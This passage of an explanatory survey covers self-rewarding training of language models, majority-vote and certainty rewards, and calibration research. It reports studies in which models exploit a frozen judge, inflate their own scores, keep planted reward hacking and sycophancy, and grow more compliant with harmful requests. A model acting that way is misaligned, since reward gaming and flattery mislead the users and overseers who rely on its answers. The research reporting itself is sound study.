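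The strongest evidence that a model can do more than agree with human raters comes from CriticGPT, which found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless", mostly in tasks that didn't involve code. A system that only predicted the raters' verdicts would have called those answers flawless too. But few judgements of harm have as clear a test as a bug, which makes a program fail whether or not a reviewer notices it. Doctors can check whether advice about warfarin leads to bleeding, but for an insulting joke, the best available standard may be what people think after hearing the arguments. If a judge disagreed with most raters about such a joke and persuaded them with reasons they could check, that would be similar to finding a bug. The reasons would have to be checkable because Wen and colleagues' models also persuaded people, but with made-up evidence.

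## Letting a model reward its own answers

In Constitutional AI, one model judged the answers of another. A developer can also have the policy reward its own answers. A fixed reward model goes out of date as the policy changes, but if the policy is also the judge, its judging might improve along with its answers. It might even learn to judge better than the people whose comparisons it was first trained on.

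A model can reward its own answers in several ways. Some methods have it write a score for each answer, others count how often its answers agree, and others use the probabilities it gave to its own tokens. A model that gets a question right in some samples and wrong in others contains more information than any one sample shows, and a self-reward may be able to use that information. But a model that never learned about a drug's interaction with warfarin can't discover it by rereading its own answer.

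Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) survey these methods in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. They point out that people still supply the goals, the initial data, the tools and the safety limits, but no longer need to judge each new answer. They also warn that the less a reward depends on independent evidence, the easier it is to exploit and the harder its errors are to catch.

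### Scores the model writes

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used the most direct method. Each round of training worked like this:

1. A fixed chatbot, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new prompts in the style of human-written examples.
2. The policy wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The policy then received each answer with instructions to award up to five points, for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and to justify the total. It scored every answer three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.
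4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair, unless their scores were equal.
5. The researchers trained the policy on these pairs with DPO, and the new policy started the next round.

The team first fine-tuned a base model, Llama 2 70B, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they had a model write scores and justifications, and kept those whose scores put the answers in the same order as people had.

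| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the human examples | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| After one round of self-reward | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The win rate doubled, but GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and the answers had become more than twice as long. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one, and saw the same trend. This gives the result some support, although people also like long answers.

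The model's judging improved by 3 percentage points over the two rounds. The human judging examples had contributed far more, since agreement was only 65.1% without them. The wording of the instructions mattered even more. Agreement fell to 26.6% when the prompt described five grades of quality instead of five separate points, presumably because many answers got the same grade.

The model didn't seem to learn new facts or get better at reasoning. Over the two rounds, its accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on the GSM8K word problems and from 35.5% to 31.9% on a set of factual questions. Yuan and colleagues think the training mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also notes that this kind of self-reward performs poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps of its reasoning instead.

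The policy chose its own training pairs, but the team used another company's model, Anthropic's Claude 2, to help decide when to stop training and so which version to keep. Every 200 training steps, Claude 2 compared the policy's latest answers to 253 prompts with its earlier answers.

### Training the judge too

A policy that keeps improving against a judge that barely improves will eventually over-optimise. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tries to prevent this by having the model also judge its own judgements. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained, and first trained it on the same human-ranked judging examples that Yuan and colleagues had used.

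In each round the model wrote seven answers per prompt and judged every answer 11 times. It then took the answer whose scores varied most, compared its judgements of that answer two at a time, and picked the one in each pair that applied the scoring rules better. The researchers turned these wins and losses into Elo ratings and trained the model to prefer the highest-rated judgement over the lowest-rated one. They also trained it on pairs of answers, as before.

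The researchers also changed how they picked the preferred and rejected answers, to stop the model's answers from getting longer. Suppose the best answer scores 4.8 and the worst 3.8. With the setting used in the last round, the preferred answer is the shortest one scoring at least 4.4, and the rejected answer is the longest one scoring 4.2 or less. Average length then stayed at about 2,000 characters.

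After four rounds, the model's length-corrected win rate had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%. This result is more convincing than Yuan and colleagues' because longer answers can't easily explain it. However, the same procedure reached 35.5% without training the judge, so most of the gain came from ordinary self-reward plus the length control.

It is also unclear how much the judge improved. On 170 pairs of answers where GPT-4 had picked a winner, the final model agreed with GPT-4's choice 57.4% of the time and the original chatbot 56.0%, a difference that could easily be chance with so few pairs. On pairs that each model selected from a set of answers, agreement was 64.5% with judge training and 64.4% without it. The gap had been larger in the second round, when the figures were 61.6% and 54.9%.

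Meanwhile, the model's judging became strongly biased toward high scores. When the model compared two judgements that gave different scores, it chose the more generous one 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. The average score it gave rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. Raising every score equally would leave the training pairs unchanged, but scores can't go above 5, so good and excellent answers end up with nearly the same score. Nothing in the loop could correct this, because the model that gave the scores also decided whether they were too high. The researchers trained the judging only in the first two rounds.

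Another bias is a model's preference for its own text, which Pan and colleagues listed among the known faults of AI feedback. This bias does less harm when all the candidate answers come from the model itself, because a fixed bonus for familiar text would cancel out. It would matter if the model gave a larger bonus to the answers most typical of it, because training would then narrow the policy's style with each round. It would also matter if the developer later used the same judge on human writing or another model's answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports limited improvement in judging answers that the model hadn't written, so the skill a model gains from judging its own answers may not carry over to judging other text.

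### Agreement among samples

When a question has one short answer, the model doesn't need to write a score. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model answers the same question many times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. Each sample earns a reward of 1 if it gives that answer and 0 otherwise. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drew 64 samples per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them with GRPO. They call the method "test-time" because the model trains on the test questions, without seeing the correct answers.

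Whether the vote is right depends on how often the model is right to begin with. Suppose a question has only two plausible answers and the model picks the correct one with probability $p$. With nine samples, the correct answer wins the vote if it appears at least five times:

$$P(\text{correct label}) = \sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k} p^k (1-p)^{9-k}$$

This comes to about 73% if $p$ is 0.6 and about 27% if $p$ is 0.4. Drawing more samples widens the gap, to about 95% and 5% with 65 samples. Training therefore tends to strengthen whichever answer the model already gives most often.

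On a test of 100 such questions, a model might be right 60% of the time on 60 of them and 40% of the time on the other 40, for an average score of 52%. If training makes the model always give its most frequent answer, the score rises to 60%. A developer who looked only at the average would see an improvement, but the model now gives the same wrong answer every time to 40 questions it used to get right in four samples out of ten. If one of these is the warfarin question, a patient who asks it twice no longer gets the conflicting replies that might have made her call a pharmacist.

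It would also be hard to undo, because under GRPO the policy learns nothing more from a question once all the samples agree. The reward doesn't require the answer to fit the question, so a policy that replied "1" to everything would receive the maximum reward.

With more than two possible answers, the correct one can lead with far less than half the votes, provided that the wrong answers are scattered. This helps explain why TTRL worked as well as it did:

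| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | AIME 2024 | 4.6% | 10.0% |
| Mistral Nemo Instruct | AIME 2024 | 0.8% | 0% |

In the imaginary test, training could at best raise the model's score to that of its own initial majority vote. Zuo and colleagues found that real models can exceed that limit. On one set of competition problems, a small model's average score after training was more than 20 points above that of its original majority vote. The model probably learned habits on questions where the vote was right and applied them to questions where the vote had been wrong. Consistent with this, training on one set of problems also raised scores on others. On MATH-500, TTRL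 did almost as well as training on the same questions with the true answers.

Zuo and colleagues also explain how training can work when many of the votes are wrong. At the start of training on AIME, the most common answer was correct for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched those the true answer would have given. Most samples were wrong in different ways, so they didn't match the most common answer and correctly received a reward of 0, even when that answer was also wrong.

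This is true, but the 92% makes the signal look better than it is. Suppose 10 of 64 samples give the same wrong answer, 6 give the right one, and 48 are scattered among other wrong answers. Those 48 correctly get a reward of 0, so 75% of the rewards are accurate. But each of the 10 samples with the popular wrong answer gets an advantage of about +2.3, and every other sample gets −0.4, including the 6 that were right. Training on this question moves the model towards the wrong answer, even though most of the rewards are accurate. The improvement has to come from the questions where the vote was right.

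Some of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, the smallest Qwen model got 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems right and 36.3% of the medium ones, which is strange if difficulty was holding it back. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, out of a limit of 3,072. After training, it got 71.2% of these problems right and used 624 tokens on average. Plausibly, the untrained model often rambled or failed to state a final answer, and the vote rewarded finishing. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%, and Zuo and colleagues conclude that the method fails where the model lacks the necessary background.

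People had written all of these questions, each with a single answer that a program could extract and compare. The Qwen2.5-Math models had also received specialised training in mathematics. The researchers had to find settings that worked, since training failed with an unsuitable temperature or batch size. A developer could easily recognise the failed runs without an answer key, because their answers stayed scattered.

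Later papers focus on cases where the majority answer is wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the most common answer to a complex problem may reflect a systematic mistake, and that majority voting discards all other information about the distribution of answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and otherwise relies more on marking answers as wrong. The required level of agreement is still set by trial and error. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the field lacks a formal account of when majority-vote labels are reliable.

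### The model's own certainty

A vote needs answers that a program can compare, which rules out essays and most programs. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced a method called Intuitor that needs only the probabilities the model computes anyway. The reward measures how far those probabilities are, at each position in the answer, from an even spread over the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and an answer of $T$ tokens,

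$$\text{self-certainty} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(-\frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,p_{t,j}\big)\right)$$

where $p_{t,j}$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $t$. With a vocabulary of just four tokens, an even spread scores 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.43, and 0.97 with three of 0.01 scores 2.08. GRPO then uses this score as the reward.

Zhao and colleagues trained small Qwen models on 7,500 mathematics problems without the answers. They also trained copies with the known answers and with a vote, which allows a direct comparison. The results for the model with 3 billion parameters were as follows:

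| Source of reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Writing programs | Predicting a program's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Known answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Own certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Rewarding the model's certainty worked slightly less well on mathematics than rewarding matches with known answers, but it worked better on programming, which the training hadn't covered. Zhao and colleagues attribute the programming result to the longer reasoning that the certainty reward encouraged, since the model began to explain its plan before writing code. Each result is a single percentage for one small model, so the advantage in programming needs more testing than the similarity in mathematics.

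The 1.5-billion-parameter model is another example of how misleading a large gain can be. Its score on GSM8K rose from 0.2% to 71.1%, but the untrained model had mostly produced repetitive nonsense when given a chat-style prompt, so the 0.2% was almost no evidence of how well it could do arithmetic.

Most close variations of the method failed. When a frozen copy of the starting model measured certainty, the policy began exploiting it after about 100 updates by answering the question and then adding another, already solved problem, which the frozen copy scored as very certain text. Answers suddenly got much longer and accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the current policy measured its own certainty. Training also collapsed when the team maximised certainty directly, without GRPO's comparison between answers, and when they rewarded low entropy, a closely related measure of confidence.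 The successful version may be more stable for good reasons, but so many similar versions failed that a developer should be cautious about running it for much longer or on a much larger model.

Humans contributed less here than in the other methods, but they supplied the problems, the prompt format and everything in the model's original training text. The team also used a KL penalty, and accuracy was highest when the penalty was moderate.

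### Starting from a model with a fault

If self-reward strengthens what a model already tends to do, it could also strengthen bad behaviour. Africa and Mani (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They deliberately gave a fault to each of seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. To make a model sycophantic, they trained it on conversations in which the user proposed the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. The model then also tended to confirm wrong proposals.

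This produced 108 faulty models. The researchers trained them further with seven methods that make a model more consistent with itself, such as keeping its most confident answer or having it revise its own draft. In more than 600 runs, they measured the fault before and after:

| Fault | Share of runs in which it became less common |
|---|---|
| Cheating on the stated task (reward hacking) | 63% |
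| Broad misbehaviour after training on narrow bad advice | 72% |
| Reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

Africa and Mani suggest that the difference comes from how stable each behaviour is. The cheating models tried many different tricks, while the sycophantic ones nearly always gave the same kind of praise and agreement. As with voting, uniform behaviour gets stronger and scattered behaviour gets weaker.

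The experiment only partly supports this explanation. If choosing high-scoring answers were responsible, those answers should contain either more or less of the fault than low-scoring ones. But in most cases the scores had little relation to the fault, and the methods often worked about as well with only a single answer. Training models on their own most likely answers reduced cheating by 7 percentage points and left sycophancy almost unchanged. Keeping the most confident answer raised sycophancy by 4 points, and revising drafts raised it by 8. So training a model on its own text may be enough to reduce its cheating, while scoring and revising seem to have made sycophancy worse.

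One of the seven methods is called "self-rewarding" and raised sycophancy by 6 points, but it differs from Yuan and colleagues' procedure. In this method, the model wrote one answer per prompt, scored it, and was then trained to reproduce the answer with the score in front, so it never chose between answers. The result is a reason to test real self-rewarding models for sycophancy, but it doesn't show that they would become more sycophantic.

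A more uniform side effect was that the models complied more with harmful requests. On a standard set of these requests, the faulty models had almost never helped, and their average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after the further training. The score rose in 489 of 494 runs. The faults were artificial and models did much of the grading, so the numbers may not apply to commercial chatbots. But a developer who checks a model's safety before this kind of training should check it again afterwards.

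### Safeguards

Human data most clearly helps when it is used before self-training begins. The human-ranked examples gave Yuan and colleagues' model most of its skill at judging. In Africa and Mani's experiment, consistency training made sycophancy 20 points more common in models built on Llama's base versions, but had almost no effect on those built on the versions Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Adding fresh human judgements during self-training makes sense because they could overturn an answer on which all the samples agree. However, neither Yuan and colleagues nor the Meta-Rewarding project added any once the rounds had started, so their results don't show how many would be enough.

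Independent evidence is easier to get for tasks with a reliable check. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, known answers beat voting by less than a point on GSM8K, so they add little where the model's most common answer is usually right. They matter much more on hard questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and proposes using a tool to check answers before the vote. If five of nine samples give 398 for 17 × 24, a calculator can stop training from reinforcing the mistake. No tool can check most advice or creative writing this way.

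The evidence for using a fixed outside judge as the reward instead is poor. When a 34-billion-parameter reward model chose the answers in the Meta-Rewarding experiments, the win rate after one round was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% when the small chatbot judged itself. This was slightly below the 25.5% before the round, perhaps because the reward model favoured long answers. Africa and Mani also used an outside reward model to choose answers, and again cheating fell and sycophancy rose. An outside judge can have the same bias as the model being trained, especially if both learned from people who like agreement.

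An outside judge may be more useful for deciding when to stop training. The policy never trains on that judge's verdicts, so it has less opportunity to exploit them. Yuan and colleagues used Claude 2 in this way, but they don't report what would have happened without it. Zhao and colleagues' failed run better illustrates the benefit, since stopping before the hundredth update would have avoided the collapse. The sudden jump in answer length would have warned even someone without an answer key. A slow drift towards sycophancy has no such warning sign, so a developer would have to test for it specifically.

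### What the gains say about the model

None of these methods gives the model outside facts during training, apart from whatever the questions contain, yet its answers improve. Part of the improvement comes from a rambling base model learning to finish its answers. Almost any training that favours orderly text might achieve that, but it can't explain all of the improvement. When Zhao and colleagues replaced certainty with random rewards, training collapsed, so the certainty scores in their experiment must have carried some information about which answers were better. (Random rewards have had different effects in other experiments.) The Llama chatbot in the Meta-Rewarding project already gave orderly answers, and its own scores still helped it improve.

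In the nine-sample example, a model that is right 60% of the time picks the correct answer 73% of the time by voting. The extra accuracy comes from the model's own distribution of answers, which a single sample doesn't reveal, and training makes it available in one attempt. Written scores work in a similar way if a model can recognise a good answer more reliably than it can produce one. When self-reward succeeds, it shows that the model's judgements contained usable information that its first answers did not.

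## Testing whether a model can tell when it is right

Self-reward uses a model's judgement of its own answers to train it to give better ones. That judgement can also help users directly. For example, a chatbot that detects a doubtful answer to a patient's question about warfarin can send her to a pharmacist.

### Measuring confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Researchers often sort answers into ten groups by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers, and average the differences.

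The Brier score works on single answers. If the model gives answer $i$ a confidence of $q_i$, and $c_i$ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, then

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - c_i)^2$$

and lower is better. A model that always says 90% and is right 70% of the time scores 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. Had it said 70%, it would have scored 0.21. Saying 50% every time also gives 0.25, so the overconfident model's numbers are no better than a shrug. More generally, a model that is right with frequency $p$ and always states $q$ scores $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$. The second part is the cost of bad calibration, and it disappears only when the stated confidence is accurate.

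A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the wrong answers. Suppose the more accurate of the two chatbots compared earlier, which is right 95 times in 100, assigns 95% to every answer, while the other, which is right 70 times in 100, assigns 5% to 28 of its 30 wrong answers and 97% to the rest of its answers. The less accurate chatbot then has the better Brier score, about 0.02 compared with 0.05, since lower is better.

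Another measure, the AUROC, depends only on the order of the confidence levels. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The chatbot that always says 95% gets 0.5, the same as guessing, and the doubting one gets about 0.97.

### Before and after post-training

Early language models did badly on these tests. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) concluded that the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were not well calibrated on question answering.

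Two years later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) got much better results at Anthropic with base models of up to 52 billion parameters, reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They listed the possible answers to a question as (A), (B), (C) and so on, and recorded the probability the model gave each letter. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, and calibration generally improved with size.

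The results depended heavily on the question format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Choosing it correctly requires a model to reject all the other answers rather than just compare them, which is closer to what a patient needs from a chatbot that might be wrong.

Post-training seemed to undo the good calibration. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) plotted GPT-4's confidence against its accuracy on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The base model was highly calibrated, and the post-trained one was significantly worse. Kadavath and colleagues saw the same in models trained with RLHF, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed calibration on three different tests.

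The softmax formula shows why this can work. Suppose a base model assigns two options accurate probabilities of 70% and 30%. If RLHF multiplies the gap between their scores by 2.5, the probabilities become 89% and 11%. Dividing the new scores by 2.5 restores the original probabilities. The training has made the model overconfident but preserved the information about which answers were doubtful. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that no single temperature can correct.

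Calibration also differs a lot between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on official practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 was right 93% of the time on answers to which it gave an average probability of 0.96. GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time on answers with a similar probability. These were again multiple-choice questions, and doctors don't usually have a list of answers to choose from when they treat patients.

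### Calibration over meanings

Confidence in a free-form answer is harder to measure because the same answer can be worded in many ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" share a meaning, but a language model gives each string its own probability. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) draw 50 answers to each question and group those that mean the same thing. If 35 of the 50 are in the Paris group, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. If the model can tell when it is right, its most common answer should be correct on 70% of the questions where its confidence in that answer is 70%.

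The Apple team ran more than 650 experiments on models from four developers, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, without having been trained for it. Even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. The spread of a weak model's answers can therefore reflect how often it is right, which is a reason not to treat good calibration as a sign of general ability.

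Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the next-token training objective. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% and the alternative 30% on questions of some type, but the top answer is right only 60% of the time. The average prediction loss is then 0.696. Changing the probabilities to 60% and 40% would reduce the loss to 0.673. If the network can easily learn this change, it should already have done so during long training on prediction.

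The change is easy only if the network can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to reach each answer. This doesn't require identifying the correct answer. The researchers tested this by training a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict this way were better calibrated. The researchers fully prove only one step of the argument, that calibration is equivalent to the absence of a certain kind of easy improvement, so much of the support for the argument has to come from the experiments.

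The theory implies that calibration may fail when training stops rewarding accurate prediction. Results from three versions of Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, fit this well. The base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained with DPO was significantly overconfident. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as the original training, while DPO rewards a larger gap between a preferred answer and a rejected one.

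Calibration may also fail when the model reasons step by step, since it can't predict the result of a long calculation in advance. Base models that reasoned through school mathematics problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right but often appeared in only a modest share of the samples. If 20 of 50 samples give 18 and the rest are scattered, the method assigns 40% confidence to an answer that is almost certainly correct. Zuo and colleagues' voting method benefited from the same pattern.

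For medical advice, the biggest limitation is that the theory covers only questions like those in the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect it to hold for common misconceptions. If most web pages repeated the same error about a drug, a model could reproduce the error in 48 samples out of 50. A patient also sees only one answer, so a developer would have to draw the other samples and tell her how closely they agreed.

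### Judging an answer after writing it

Asking the model about a single answer takes less computation. Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer a question, then showed it the question again with its proposed answer and asked whether that answer was (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model gives to (A) is its confidence in the answer. This figure was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated when the model saw no examples of the task, but it became reasonably accurate with 20 examples. On short-answer tasks, the model did better if it also saw several of its other answers to the same question, presumably because the alternatives make a weak answer seem less certain.

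Answers that the largest model rated more likely true than false were correct much more often than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. Researchers use the term generation–verification gap for the difference between producing good answers and recognising them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures it by how much a model's results improve when it uses its own judgements to choose which answers to keep. If a model solves 40 out of 100 problems with one attempt at each, and 55 when it picks among several attempts, the gap is 15 points.

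Brier scores can mislead when used to compare models. A small model that fails nearly every programming task gets an excellent score by calling all its programs wrong, as Kadavath and colleagues note about their own results on code.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) distinguish recognising a flaw from describing it. At OpenAI, they trained each network to summarise one aspect of a passage, judge whether a summary had a flaw, and write a critique describing the flaw. In one example, a summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique corrected the setting to the video game Minecraft. Because one network did all three tasks, any flaw it could detect when judging a summary was in principle also available to it when writing a critique.

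People found about 50% more flaws with the help of the model's critiques. Larger models also wrote more helpful critiques. But Saunders and colleagues found no clear trend of models' critiques catching up with their yes-or-no verdicts as the models grew. They infer that even large models have relevant knowledge they don't put into words.

That inference is plausible but a little strong. A network might mark a summary as flawed because it is vague or unusually short for its topic, without representing any specific mistake. To show that the network had detected the missing fact about Minecraft, a researcher could add that fact and check that the verdict changes, then add an irrelevant fact of the same length and check that the verdict stays the same.

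A model can also be better at writing text than at judging it. West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, found that models could write text as good as people's and still do worse than people at choosing the right text from a set, or at answering questions about what they had just written. This doesn't contradict Kadavath and colleagues, because whether judging is easier than producing an answer depends on the task. Checking a sum is easier than working it out, but spotting the one false sentence in a fluent essay may be harder than writing another fluent essay. Someone who wants to use a model as its own judge should compare how well it does both on the task they have in mind.

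### Revising without outside help

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models can find and fix their own mistakes without any information about whether their answers were right. GPT-4's accuracy on school word problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review. Some earlier work had reported gains, but it had used the known answers to decide when to stop revising, which prevented the models from changing correct answers to wrong ones.

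Reviewing its answers can make a model less accurate if most of them are already right. Suppose 95 of 100 answers are right and review spoils 1% of the right ones. The model must then correct 19% of its wrong answers to break even. If only half its answers are right, correcting 1% of the wrong ones is enough. A request to check an answer may also suggest that something is wrong with it. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants gave up correct answers when users asked whether they were sure, and a developer's automatic "review your answer" prompt can have the same effect.

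Huang and colleagues tested models that predate current reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought and reward for correct final answers. A reasoning model can recheck its work before it commits to an answer, and the training reinforces rechecking when it helps. The bad result from 2023 is therefore weak evidence about whether these models can correct themselves while reasoning. It is still a good reason to be wary of adding a review step at the end, because a model that has already caught its easy mistakes leaves fewer for the review to fix, while the review can still change just as many right answers to wrong ones.

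### Rewarding accurate confidence

The usual rewards encourage guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a model with a 10% chance of being right should guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most benchmarks are graded this way and so favour models that guess. They propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model the size of the deduction. If the deduction is 3 points, an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p - 3(1-p)$, which is positive only if $p$ is above 75%.

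A reward can also score the stated confidence. In a method called RLCR, by Damani, Puri and colleagues, the model writes an answer and a confidence $q$, and a Brier penalty is subtracted from the usual reward. For a model that is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p - \big[p(1-p) + (q-p)^2\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

A model that is 70% likely to be right receives an average reward of 0.49 if it outputs a confidence of 70%, and 0.45 if it outputs 90%. Under an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, it would average 0.70 in both cases. The formula also gives the model no incentive to answer badly on purpose. When its confidence matches its probability $p$ of being right, its average reward is $p^2$, which rises with accuracy, while an answer that is certainly wrong receives 0 at best.

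RLCR works only when the correct answer is known. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to open-ended requests, which have no answer key. The models answered a request and then predicted the scores, from 0 to 9, that GPT-5.4 as judge would give the answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

Training alternated between two steps. In one, the model learned by GRPO from a reward weighted 70% on the judge's scores for the answer and 30% on how well the model had predicted those scores. In the other, the researchers replaced the predicted scores with the judge's real ones and fine-tuned the model with the loss computed only on those few tokens. They repeated the cycle 15 times.

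The measure of success is $(1 - \text{MAE}/9)^2$, where MAE is the average distance between the model's scores and the judge's. Zhang and colleagues call this calibration, but it is agreement with a judge, and nothing in it depends on whether a claim is true. The results for a base model with 4 billion parameters, on four sets of everyday requests, were as follows:

| Requests | Before training | RLCR adapted to this task (about 5,000 prompts) | Alternating method (160 prompts) |
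|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.632 | 0.675 | 0.731 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.702 | 0.716 | 0.746 |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 0.517 | 0.547 | 0.609 |
| WildBench v2 | 0.504 | 0.541 | 0.609 |

If every prediction were off by the same amount, 0.632 would mean an error of about 1.8 points per score, and 0.731 an error of about 1.3. The new method also did better on a larger Llama model, and when two judges not used in training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored the answers.

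Although there were only 160 training prompts, the model went through them 15 times and wrote eight answers to each one every time, so it could learn from as many as 19,200 judged answers. The adapted version of RLCR used about four times as many. Much of the improvement in prediction came from training the model to copy the judge's scores directly. With this training and no reinforcement learning, it reached 0.606 on Arena-Hard and 0.601 on WildBench.

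Zhang and colleagues make the larger claim that the base model could already evaluate itself and that training only brought out this ability, but their evidence for this is weak. They compare the untrained model with random guessing, but they also say that the judge's scores are mostly in the middle of the range. A model that wrote the same typical scores every time would beat random guessing without evaluating anything, and they don't report how well it would do.

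In two of the researchers' examples, the untrained model wrongly described the AK-47 as a bullpup rifle and gave poor advice to someone whose flashcard program kept crashing. It scored both answers 8 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and 2 for complexity and verbosity, while the judge gave both 2 for helpfulness. These are only two cases, and the researchers chose them to show what training improves, but the identical scores look more like a habit than an evaluation. After training, the scores varied with the answer.

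Each condition had one training run, and every evaluator was a language model. A model trained this way would also learn to predict the judge's mistakes. If the judge believes invented quotations, as Wen and colleagues' readers did, the model would be correct to predict a high score for an answer that contains them. That prediction would be worse for the warfarin patient than having no confidence score.

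### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

A chatbot that learns to say accurately how likely it is to be right might be drawing on something about itself, or it might have learned that certain questions are hard, such as those about rare drugs. A pharmacist who had never used the chatbot could make the second kind of prediction by reading the question.

Asking a model whether its proposed answer is true tests its knowledge of the world, so it doesn't settle whether the model can tell when it is right. Kadavath and colleagues note that a model usually can't distinguish text it wrote from text someone else supplied, so judging its own answer is the same task as judging someone else's. To get closer to self-knowledge, they trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the share that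 were correct as the training target.

On trivia, the predictions were accurate. On other tasks, the results depended on what the training had covered:

| Task | AUROC / Brier score, trained on trivia only | AUROC / Brier score, trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
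| Writing Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| School word problems | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

A model trained only on trivia could tell easy sums from hard ones very well, but the probabilities it gave were inaccurate. When it predicted whether it could supply the last word of a passage, it gave low probabilities to almost every passage. As a result, its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%.

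The predictions also responded to new information. The largest model predicted an 18% chance of answering correctly when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and a 78% chance when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. On word problems, correct hints raised the predictions, incorrect hints raised them less, and hints from a different problem lowered them. The predictions therefore can't come from a fixed list of hard topics, but they could still come from a general sense of difficulty, since anyone would expect a question to be easier with the answer on the page.

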